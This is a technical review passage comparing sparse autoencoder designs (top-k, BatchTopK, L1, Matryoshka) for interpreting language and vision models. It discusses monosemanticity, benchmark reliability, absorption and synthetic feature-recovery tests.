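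If the features' directions are at right angles, the L1 penalty subtracts λ/2 from every active value and sets any value below λ/2 to zero. With λ = 2, strengths of 5, 3, 2 and 0.8 become 4, 2, 1 and 0. A top-k autoencoder with k = 2 turns them into 5, 3, 0 and 0. It keeps the two strongest values exact but drops the feature with strength 2, which it would have kept in full on an input where at most one other feature was stronger.

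Shrinkage makes the reconstructed features too weak, but it doesn't make a latent respond to more of them. A sparse autoencoder that reconstructs better therefore doesn't necessarily have more selective latents.

### The results of 2024

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained top-k autoencoders with up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-2 Small and GPT-4. The top-k autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately than L1 autoencoders with the same number of active latents, and the gap grew as the total number of latents increased.

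One test of shrinkage fixed which latents were active on each input and adjusted only their strengths to get the best reconstruction. The strengths tended to rise in L1 autoencoders but not in top-k ones. This correction closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two, so the top-k autoencoders must also have chosen better latents or learned better output vectors.

Another test by Gao and colleagues bears more directly on meaning. They built a set of short token patterns with wildcards from up to 16 random activations of a latent, then checked how many of 16 other activations the patterns matched. The share matched was more than 1.5 times as high for top-k latents as for L1 latents, while the patterns' precision was less than 10 per cent lower. They conclude that the top-k limit makes random activations more consistent by setting weak ones to zero.

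This resembles the effect of keeping only the strongest responses of ordinary neurons. The test also doesn't measure how many meanings a latent has. A latent that responded to "dog" and "1987" would yield two patterns, and both would match new examples. Gao and colleagues judged many random activations of their latents, especially in GPT-4, "not yet adequately monosemantic".

### One budget for a whole batch

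A fixed k gives a full stop as many active latents as a dense legal phrase. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, set the budget for a whole batch instead. With n inputs in the batch, they keep the n × k largest activations, wherever they occur. Here is an example with three inputs and k = 2:

| Input | Values before the limit | Kept by top-k | Kept by BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
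| 1 | 9, 8, 7, 1 | 9, 8 | 9, 8, 7 |
| 2 | 6, 5, 2, 1 | 6, 5 | 6, 5 |
| 3 | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 4, 3 | 4 |

In the trained autoencoders, some inputs had a single active latent and others had more than 80. BatchTopK reconstructed the activations of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B more accurately than ordinary top-k with the same average number of active latents.

After training a BatchTopK autoencoder, Bussmann and colleagues replace the batch step with one threshold for all latents, so that the result for one input doesn't depend on the others in its batch. The threshold is the smallest activation kept in a batch, averaged over many batches. A latent is then active whenever it exceeds the threshold, however strong the other latents are, so latents compete only during training. Bussmann and colleagues expected BatchTopK latents to be about as interpretable as ordinary top-k latents but did not test this.

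### Eight metrics

In *SAEBench*, the broadest comparison, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, and scored them on eight metrics. Each autoencoder had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with 20 to 1,000 active on an average input.

The Matryoshka autoencoder adds nested groups of latents to BatchTopK. The smaller groups must also rebuild the activations on their own, which encourages them to learn general features and leave the details to the other latents. The table compares designs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma. "ReLU" is the standard L1 autoencoder, and the last column refers to the usual range of up to about 200 active latents.

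| Metric | What it tests | Top-k against ReLU | Best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model works with rebuilt activations | Better | BatchTopK, then top-k |
| Absorption | Whether a general latent has arbitrary gaps | Better | Matryoshka |
| RAVEL | Whether one attribute can change without others | Better | Matryoshka |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few latents removes a bias | Better | Matryoshka |
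| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting a class's latents spares other classes | Better | Matryoshka |
| Sparse probing | How well one latent detects a known concept | Close | Matryoshka |
| Automated interpretability | How well a description predicts activity | No clear difference | None |
| Unlearning | Whether deleting latents removes chosen knowledge | Close | None |

In absorption, a latent for words beginning with S, for example, may be active on 95 per cent of such words but inactive on an arbitrary 5 per cent, because more specific latents encode that information there instead. Sparsity encourages this because fewer latents are then active on those words. The general latent still has one meaning, but the feature may be present even when the latent is inactive.

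RAVEL comes closest to testing whether latents have separate meanings. One example tries to change latents so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken in Paris. A latent that represented both country and language would make this impossible.

The Matryoshka design uses the same batch-level limit as BatchTopK but does better on five metrics. The nested groups must account for the difference, so the training method can matter as much as the limit on active latents.

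### How sparsity and width change the ranking

At fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK autoencoders preserve the most of the model's performance, followed by top-k and then ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most designs preserve about the same amount, though ReLU still preserves less. On sparse probing, however, ReLU autoencoders with more than 200 active latents had the best scores.

No single level of sparsity was best on every measure. Latents were often easier to describe when fewer were active, but allowing more active latents improved reconstruction and RAVEL scores and reduced absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a very tight limit forces several concepts into one latent, which fits the earlier counting argument. They recommend 50 to 150 active latents as a compromise.

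Wider autoencoders preserved more of the model's performance and scored higher on interpretability. But absorption got worse with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka autoencoders. Wider top-k autoencoders were also worse at removing spurious correlations, perhaps because each concept had split into several narrower latents.

### How far to trust the metrics

Some of these wins are weak evidence. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of the benchmark's tests and recommends against using two of them, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. On artificial data, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation scores, at the test's usual setting, did not correlate with how well autoencoders had learned the true features. At some settings, scores on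 both tests fell as training went on.

The audit also found that scores from two single runs of the sparse probing test with one latent must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable. Karvonen and colleagues report that scores on this test fell within a narrow range, so it may not distinguish the designs. Chanin measured the noise on a JumpReLU autoencoder, which learns a threshold for each latent, but found similar patterns in other autoencoders.

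The automated interpretability test has a different weakness. It uses 14 passages for each latent: ten random ones, the two that activate the latent most strongly, and two from a sample that favours strong activations. A judge that always answered "inactive" would usually be right on ten of the 14, a score of 0.71. Because few passages activate the latent, and nearly all of those do so strongly, the test also provides little information about weak activations, where L1 and top-k latents should differ most. In a separate check by Karvonen and colleagues, top-k latents trained on a language model with random weights scored only slightly lower than those trained on the finished model.

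The better evidence for top-k over L1 comes from reconstruction, absorption and RAVEL. Only RAVEL tests whether latents separate different properties, and it covers just six attributes of cities and Nobel Prize winners.

### A contrary result from biology

Top-k did worst in a comparison in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2024). Schuster simulated gene activity from known hidden variables and compressed the data with an ordinary autoencoder. He then trained L1 and top-k sparse autoencoders on the compressed data and looked for latents that matched the original variables.

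The simplest L1 autoencoders had the best trade-off between recovering variables and avoiding duplicates, and top-k ones had the worst. As Schuster widened the top-k autoencoders, the number of latents per variable grew roughly exponentially, regardless of k. In L1 autoencoders, the penalty's strength controlled this growth.

Duplicates are a different problem from polysemantic latents, since ten latents for one variable can each have a single meaning. A fixed limit may encourage duplicates when an input has fewer than k variables, because activating the spare latents is not penalised. Schuster also reports that sparsity rose sharply once k fell below 50 per cent, which suggests that some of the limits were far looser than those in language-model autoencoders. The result is still a good reason not to assume that top-k is better for every kind of data.

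### Concept overlap and separability

Several researchers have tried to measure monosemanticity more directly. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoder latents with the coordinates of Gemma 2 2B's hidden state. For each concept in a data set, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation, and then calculated the share of listed units that appeared on every list. For parts of speech, the share was about 38 per cent for the hidden state, 18 per cent for an autoencoder with 16,000 latents, and lower still for one with 65,000.

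They also measured how much a unit's activations differ between concepts. The score, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if a unit's activations have the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap.

| Concepts | Hidden state | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
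| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

A latent can get a high score without having a single meaning. If its activation is always 1 on sports news and 5 on business news, the two distributions never overlap and the score is 1, although the latent responds to both. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this and argue that such a latent may still count as monosemantic. The overlap measure has the opposite problem, because a latent for something general, such as the start of a sentence, could appear on every list and still have one meaning.

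Hidden-state coordinates are also a weak baseline, since they need not have individual meanings. The autoencoders used JumpReLU, so the results support sparse autoencoders in general but don't favour top-k over L1.

### Coherence and the size of k

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, compared top-k with BatchTopK on three vision models. They score a latent by taking many pairs of images that activate it and averaging how much the two images' active latents overlap. For example, when scoring a latent for wings, if one image activates wings, beak, feathers and sky, and the other activates wings, beak, feathers and water, they share three of five latents, so the pair scores 0.6.

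Top-k latents with k = 10 scored clearly higher than those with k = 32 or 64. BatchTopK latents scored lower, and their scores depended less on k. Filus and Pokuciński did not test L1 autoencoders.

This score is biased toward a small k. Two images that share only the latent in question score 1/19, or 0.05, if each has ten active latents, but 1/127, or 0.008, if each has 64. The difference matters because scores can be low, averaging 0.084 for one BatchTopK autoencoder. The score would also be misleading for a latent with one meaning that occurs in many settings, such as "red".

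However, *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) supports the effect of k with a different measure. It scores each latent by the similarity of the images that activate it, measured with a vision model. In plain top-k autoencoders with 8,192 latents, the score fell as k rose from 32 to 128 for all three vision models tested. For one of these, the classifier ViT, it fell from 0.346 to 0.155.

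A looser limit lets in weaker activations, which may lower the score without any change in what the latents have learned. But weaker activations can't be the whole explanation if the strongest ones also become more mixed, and there is some sign that they do. Jacquier and colleagues measured the share of a latent's total activation that came from its most common image class. Strong activations count more toward this share, yet for ViT it fell from 0.417 to 0.224 over the same range of k.

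### A soft penalty on top of the hard limit

Jacquier and colleagues also found that a top-k autoencoder's latents can become more selective without any change in k. The ordinary top-k loss does not penalize latents just outside the top k, so a latent may come close to being active on many unrelated images. They therefore added an L1 penalty on the activations that the limit would set to zero. The penalty applies only to latents that are active on at least one other image in the batch, because otherwise it could push unused latents further out of use.

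The penalty doesn't apply to the k active values, so it doesn't cause the usual shrinkage. The table shows the average similarity score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, without and with the penalty.

| Vision model | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.498 → 0.526 | 0.464 → 0.505 | 0.424 → 0.444 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.586 → 0.594 | 0.576 → 0.591 | 0.560 → 0.580 |
| ViT | 0.346 → 0.474 | 0.239 → 0.309 | 0.155 → 0.193 |

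Reconstruction stayed about the same with the penalty. For CLIP and SigLIP2, k = 64 with the penalty gave a slightly higher score and better reconstruction than k = 32 without it. The penalty also raised the share of a latent's activating images that belonged to its most common class, from 24 to 38 per cent for ViT with k = 32. That share understates how many latents have one meaning, because a latent for dogs would activate on many breeds, which are separate classes in ImageNet.

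A second penalty divides the sum of the activations by the square root of the sum of their squares. It is 1 for the activations (4, 0, 0, 0) and 2 for (2, 2, 2, 2), so it favours concentrating activity on few latents. Multiplying all the activations by the same number doesn't change the penalty. This penalty also usually raised the similarity scores, though by less.

These results are strong evidence that k alone doesn't determine how selective latents are. Autoencoders with the same width and k, and nearly the same reconstruction error, had clearly different scores. A top-k limit allows polysemantic latents, and the reconstruction loss doesn't remove them all.

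### Latents near the cut-off

Fixing the number of active latents also means that a small change in the input can replace one active latent with another. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* by paraphrasing texts and recording how often a latent that was active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. They used autoencoders for GPT-2 and varied width and k separately.

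| Setting | Rare latents that stayed active |
|---|---|
| k = 32 | 64.5% |
| k = 64 | 59.1% |
| k = 128 | 49.7% |
| 3,072 latents | 57.5% |
| 6,144 latents | 58.9% |
| 12,288 latents | 57.0% |

Each row averages over the other setting. "Rare" latents are active on 0.5 to 5 per cent of inputs. Raising k improved reconstruction but made rare latents less stable, while changing the width made almost no difference. Latents active on at least half the inputs nearly always survived.

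The reason is that scores near the cut-off are close together when k is large. With k = 128, the lowest-scoring active latent was less than 0.01 above the highest-scoring inactive one on 54 per cent of inputs, compared with 10 per cent at k = 32. When inputs were paraphrased, 94.1 per cent of the active latents closest to the cut-off became inactive, compared with 0.6 per cent of those furthest above it. One latent fell from 128th to 155th and became inactive, although the sentence's content had not changed.

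Forcing a wider gap at the cut-off quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare latents less stable. A more targeted training term keeps the latents that are active on the original text ranked above the latents closest to displacing them on the paraphrase. This raised stability on new texts from 46.7 to 55.5 per cent with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, but it helped little in the language model Qwen 2.5 and not at all in Gemma 2 9B.

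The size of the problem is uncertain. Huang and colleagues trained the autoencoders on single tokens but tested them on a different kind of input, averages over whole texts. Some latents may also represent exact wording, and these should turn off when the wording changes. Small changes can also cross the threshold in an L1 autoencoder, but they did not test one for comparison.

Instability in which latents are active doesn't make a latent polysemantic, but it affects how one can read a top-k code. When each latent has its own meaning, a paraphrase that deactivates one removes a weak feature and leaves the others readable, whereas if only the full set of active latents carried the meaning, the same change could alter the message.

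### Why latents are not hidden neurons

A top-k autoencoder uses the same operation as a top-k hidden layer, but its task is easier. It learns to reconstruct existing activations by minimizing squared error, so it lacks the pressure toward shared units that cross-entropy can create in a language model's own layers.

An autoencoder is also much easier to widen than the language model, which can run without it. Karvonen and colleagues tested autoencoders with a million latents on Gemma 2 2B, whose hidden state has 2,304 numbers. With so many latents, there is less need for unrelated features to share one. But Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct every possible activation vector perfectly by giving each its own latent, and we would learn nothing from those latents about the features that different inputs have in common.

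An autoencoder can also leave out some of the information in the activations. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt from 16 million latents, its loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Their fitted formula implies that with k = 32, about 30 per cent of the variance would remain unexplained at that width, and about 20 per cent however wide the autoencoder became. The missing information doesn't affect GPT-4 in normal use, because it runs on its original activations. In a language model with top-k hidden layers, later layers receive only what the k active units pass on, so there is more pressure during training to pack several features into each unit.

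## Autoencoder tests where the true features are known

A latent can look interpretable and still mix two features. Suppose a latent's output vector combines "French" and "legal". French contracts would activate it most strongly, and the description "French law" would predict its activity fairly well. In a real language model, nobody can tell whether French law is one of the model's features or a mixture created by the autoencoder. Researchers therefore also test autoencoders on artificial activations, made by adding up known feature directions, each scaled by the feature's strength.

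After training, they compare the latents' output vectors with the true directions. A common recovery score finds the learned direction rⱼ closest to each true direction uᵢ and averages the cosine similarities over all N features:

(1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(uᵢ, rⱼ)

Perfect recovery scores 1. If two features are at right angles and the closest latent to both is an equal mixture of them, each has a similarity of 0.71, so the score can be fairly high even when features are completely mixed. A set of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.24. Some researchers instead count the features whose best match exceeds a threshold such as 0.8 or 0.9, or pair each latent with a different feature.

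### When k is too small

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, began with five features at right angles, each present in 40 per cent of inputs, so an average input had two. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders, in which k is the average number of active latents per input and can be a fraction. With k = 2, the five latents matched the five features exactly. With k = 1.8, the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the feature they tended to occur with, even though training had started from the correct solution. This component was negative when the correlation was negative, and absent when there was no correlation.

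Mixing lowers the reconstruction error. In one of their examples, 40 per cent of inputs contain only the first of two features, 40 per cent contain both, and the rest contain neither. Every feature has strength 1, and k = 1. With one latent per feature, the autoencoder has to drop one feature whenever both are present. If the first latent instead points along 0.6 parts of the first feature and 0.4 parts of the second, it rebuilds the input (1, 0) as (0.69, 0.46) and the input (1, 1) as (1.15, 0.77).

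| Input | Share of inputs | Squared error, separate latents | Squared error, mixed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 40% | 0 | 0.31 |
| Both features | 40% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.15 |

This example keeps the second latent fixed on the second feature, which never occurs alone. The error falls to zero if the first latent represents only the first feature and the second represents both features together, but then no latent represents the second feature by itself.

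Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that if some inputs have more than k features, the correct latents are not even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from them. The proof implies that latents will mix even uncorrelated features. The experiment did not find this, probably because the proof leaves out biases. A bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so a latent gains only by mixing in features that occur more or less often than usual when it is active.

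In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, an autoencoder with k = 11 recovered every feature. With k = 5, every latent mixed features together, and those for common features were mixed the most. The mixed latents had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true directions under the same limit. Comparing reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore have favored the mixed latents over the true directions.

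### When k is too large, and how to choose it

With k = 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. Too high a k was also easier to fix than too low a k. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training at k = 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the autoencoder learned the right features, but many latents stayed wrong when they started at 2 and raised it to 11.

One way to choose k for a real model is to train autoencoders at several values and calculate the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of output vectors. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their vectors become more alike, so the average should be lowest near the right k. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at k = 11. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when k fell below about 200, and classifiers that used a few latents also did best near 200. Many published autoencoders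 have fewer than 100 active latents.

The curve is often nearly flat above the right k, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the method mainly for ruling out a k that is too low. There may also be no single right k, since at k = 750 some latents seemed to be active too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU autoencoders, which use a soft penalty and a separate threshold for each latent, worked better when many latents were active. In the artificial data, they settled near 11 active latents over a wide range of penalty strengths.

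A latent that mixes correlated features can still look coherent, because those features tend to occur in the same images. So the vision experiments, in which latents became more coherent as k fell to 32 or even 10, don't necessarily conflict with a k of 200.

### Absorption

Some mixing occurs even without a limit on the number of active latents. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained L1 autoencoders with four latents on four features. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then made one feature occur only when a more general one was also present, just as "short" always comes with "starts with S". The general latent was then inactive whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific latent's output vector contained both features.

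Sparsity pressure favours using one latent for two features that occur together. If both features have strength 1, two separate latents have a total activation of 2. A single latent with an output vector of length 1 that points halfway between them can rebuild the same input with an activation of 1.41, which reduces the L1 penalty by 29 per cent with no loss of accuracy. Under a top-k limit, using a single latent also frees one of the k places.

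In an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's output vector had a similarity of only 0.12 to the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the general latent's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of the feature. Switching off the "short" latent made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter, but had almost no effect after the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its output vector.

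They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and changing the width or the sparsity did not eliminate it. The "short" latent looks monosemantic because it responds to one word, but its output contains at least two features, so this kind of mixing can't be detected from the activating inputs alone.

### Larger artificial tests

Real features are correlated and hierarchical, and they probably outnumber the latents in any autoencoder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) simulated these conditions in *SynthSAEBench*, using 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 features present at a time. They trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents, of which 15 to 45 were active.

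Each latent was scored on how well its activity detected the closest feature. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 score of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained more information than the latents captured. No number of active latents gave a near-perfect score. With more latents active, the autoencoder missed fewer occurrences of a feature but produced more false alarms.

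Here too, the autoencoder with the lowest reconstruction error matched the true features poorly. It picked its latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. As the features overlapped more, its reconstruction improved but its recovery of them got worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested BatchTopK but not plain top-k. L1 autoencoders usually did worse than BatchTopK, but they matched the true directions best when the features' strengths varied widely.

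In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) directly compared plain top-k with L1. A small network first compressed 32 features into eight dimensions, keeping 22 and dropping ten. Bal then trained autoencoders with 128 latents on the compressed data and counted a feature as recovered if its best match had an absolute similarity of at least 0.9.

| Active latents, L1 / top-k | Recovered, L1 | Recovered, top-k | Error, L1 | Error, top-k |
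|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 / 4.0 | 77% | 100% | 0.0143 | 0.0106 |
| 7.9 / 9.0 | 27% | 23% | 0.0052 | 0.0006 |
| 10.7 / 12.9 | 23% | 11% | 0.0033 | 0.0003 |

An average input contained only about one of the 22 features, so even k = 4 allowed more active latents than it needed. Top-k had a clear advantage at that setting but not with more active latents. The drop at higher k is uncertain, though, because when Bal retrained the autoencoders with stricter control of numerical randomness, the one with k = 13 recovered 18 of the 22 features instead of two or three.

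Bal varied width only in the compressing network. Every feature got its own direction when there were 20 features in 20 dimensions, but with 40 to 160 features, none did if each feature was present in at most 20 per cent of inputs.

The audit also found that the recovery score can match a feature almost perfectly to a latent that is never active when the feature is present. This happened for two features in the autoencoder with k = 4. The network had stored each of them in the opposite direction to another feature. Because the score ignored the sign, a single latent was the best match for both features in a pair, but it could be active for only one of them. A recovery test should therefore check when a latent is active as well as the direction of its output vector.

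### Recovery with the right width and k

An autoencoder can have the correct width and k and still fail to recover the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with 20 present on average, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents, 20 of them active. When all features were equally common, plain top-k recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK recovered three features, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, though these three designs still explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

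Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the strict limit on each input leaves top-k with fewer alternative solutions. This is the strongest evidence that a hard limit can help latents find single features. But when some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, top-k recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the other designs 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were common. A rare feature adds little to the average error, so training only weakly favours giving it a latent.

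The Sparse Transformer provides a similar test on language, because the output vector of each of its neurons is known. Korznikov and colleagues trained a top-k autoencoder on the outputs of the middle layer, with k = 8 and 8,192 units, the same as the layer's width. The autoencoder's output vectors had an average best similarity of only 0.465 to the neurons' vectors. A transcoder of the same size, which predicted the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709.

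The autoencoder's reconstruction error was 3.8 per cent of the variance, compared with 1 per cent for the transcoder. Changing k to 4 or 16, or using BatchTopK or Matryoshka, never raised the autoencoder's similarity above 0.469. The transcoder's similarity was always at least 1.5 times as high.

Korznikov and colleagues point out that the autoencoder could have learned the true vectors, since the data had exactly the structure it assumes. They conclude that copying a computation identifies features better than copying its result. However, even with the right output vectors, the autoencoder would have to use one linear map and a top-k step to identify which eight of 8,192 overlapping vectors had been added together, given a sum with only 256 dimensions. Interference from strong neurons could easily hide weak ones. The layer selects its neurons with a linear map and a top-k step, and the transcoder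 receives the same input as the layer, so it can make the same selection. This may explain much of the transcoder's advantage.

### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether standard tests can distinguish a trained autoencoder from a partly random one on ordinary language models, where the true features are unknown. They froze either the output vectors or the encoder's weights at random values and trained everything else. In a milder version, the output vectors could move but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting directions. The table shows results for BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents on average.

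| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Accuracy of best single latent | RAVEL editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Output vectors near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Output vectors frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The version with nearly fixed output vectors also had an automated interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version. Plain top-k autoencoders showed the same pattern, so their success on artificial data did not carry over to these tests. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

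The near-random version still leaves room for learning. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that direction, which is more than the autoencoder achieved on average for the Sparse Transformer's neurons. The encoder could also learn which inputs activate each latent. Freezing the encoder tests selectivity more strictly, and when it was frozen, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

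The fully trained autoencoders were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at classification with one latent in 21, and at editing in 20. The gaps may be small partly because the tests are not sensitive enough. Chanin found that when autoencoders differ only slightly, different tests rank them in almost unrelated orders, with an average correlation of 0.08. This equally weakens the case against autoencoders and any case for them that relies on the same scores.

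### What the right k can guarantee

When k is too low, some inputs contain more features than the autoencoder can represent at once, which is one reason latents mix features. A correct k removes that reason, and in the simplest artificial data, with features at right angles and a latent for each, this was enough to recover the features exactly. A correct k does not prevent absorption, give rare features a latent or make overlapping features easy to tell apart. The correct k also changes when the autoencoder has fewer latents than there are features. With 25 latents for 50 features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the cleanest latents near k = 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present in an input, but even those latents contained parts of the rarer features.

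Defenders of autoencoders can argue that exact recovery is too strict a standard, since a latent that detects a feature with an F1 score of 0.88 is useful even if its output vector is slightly wrong. The Sparse Transformer's neurons are also an imperfect ground truth, because a neuron's vector need not correspond to one feature. If two neurons represent a single feature together, an autoencoder that merges them might describe the layer better but score worse. The failures also differ so much between designs that better training may fix some of them. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not a rejection of autoencoders.

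Another defence is that latents represent features in groups. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by giving classifiers five latents instead of one. The fully trained autoencoders beat the best partly random ones by only 3 to 8 per cent. They also object that researchers label and steer latents one at a time, which makes sense only if individual latents have meanings.
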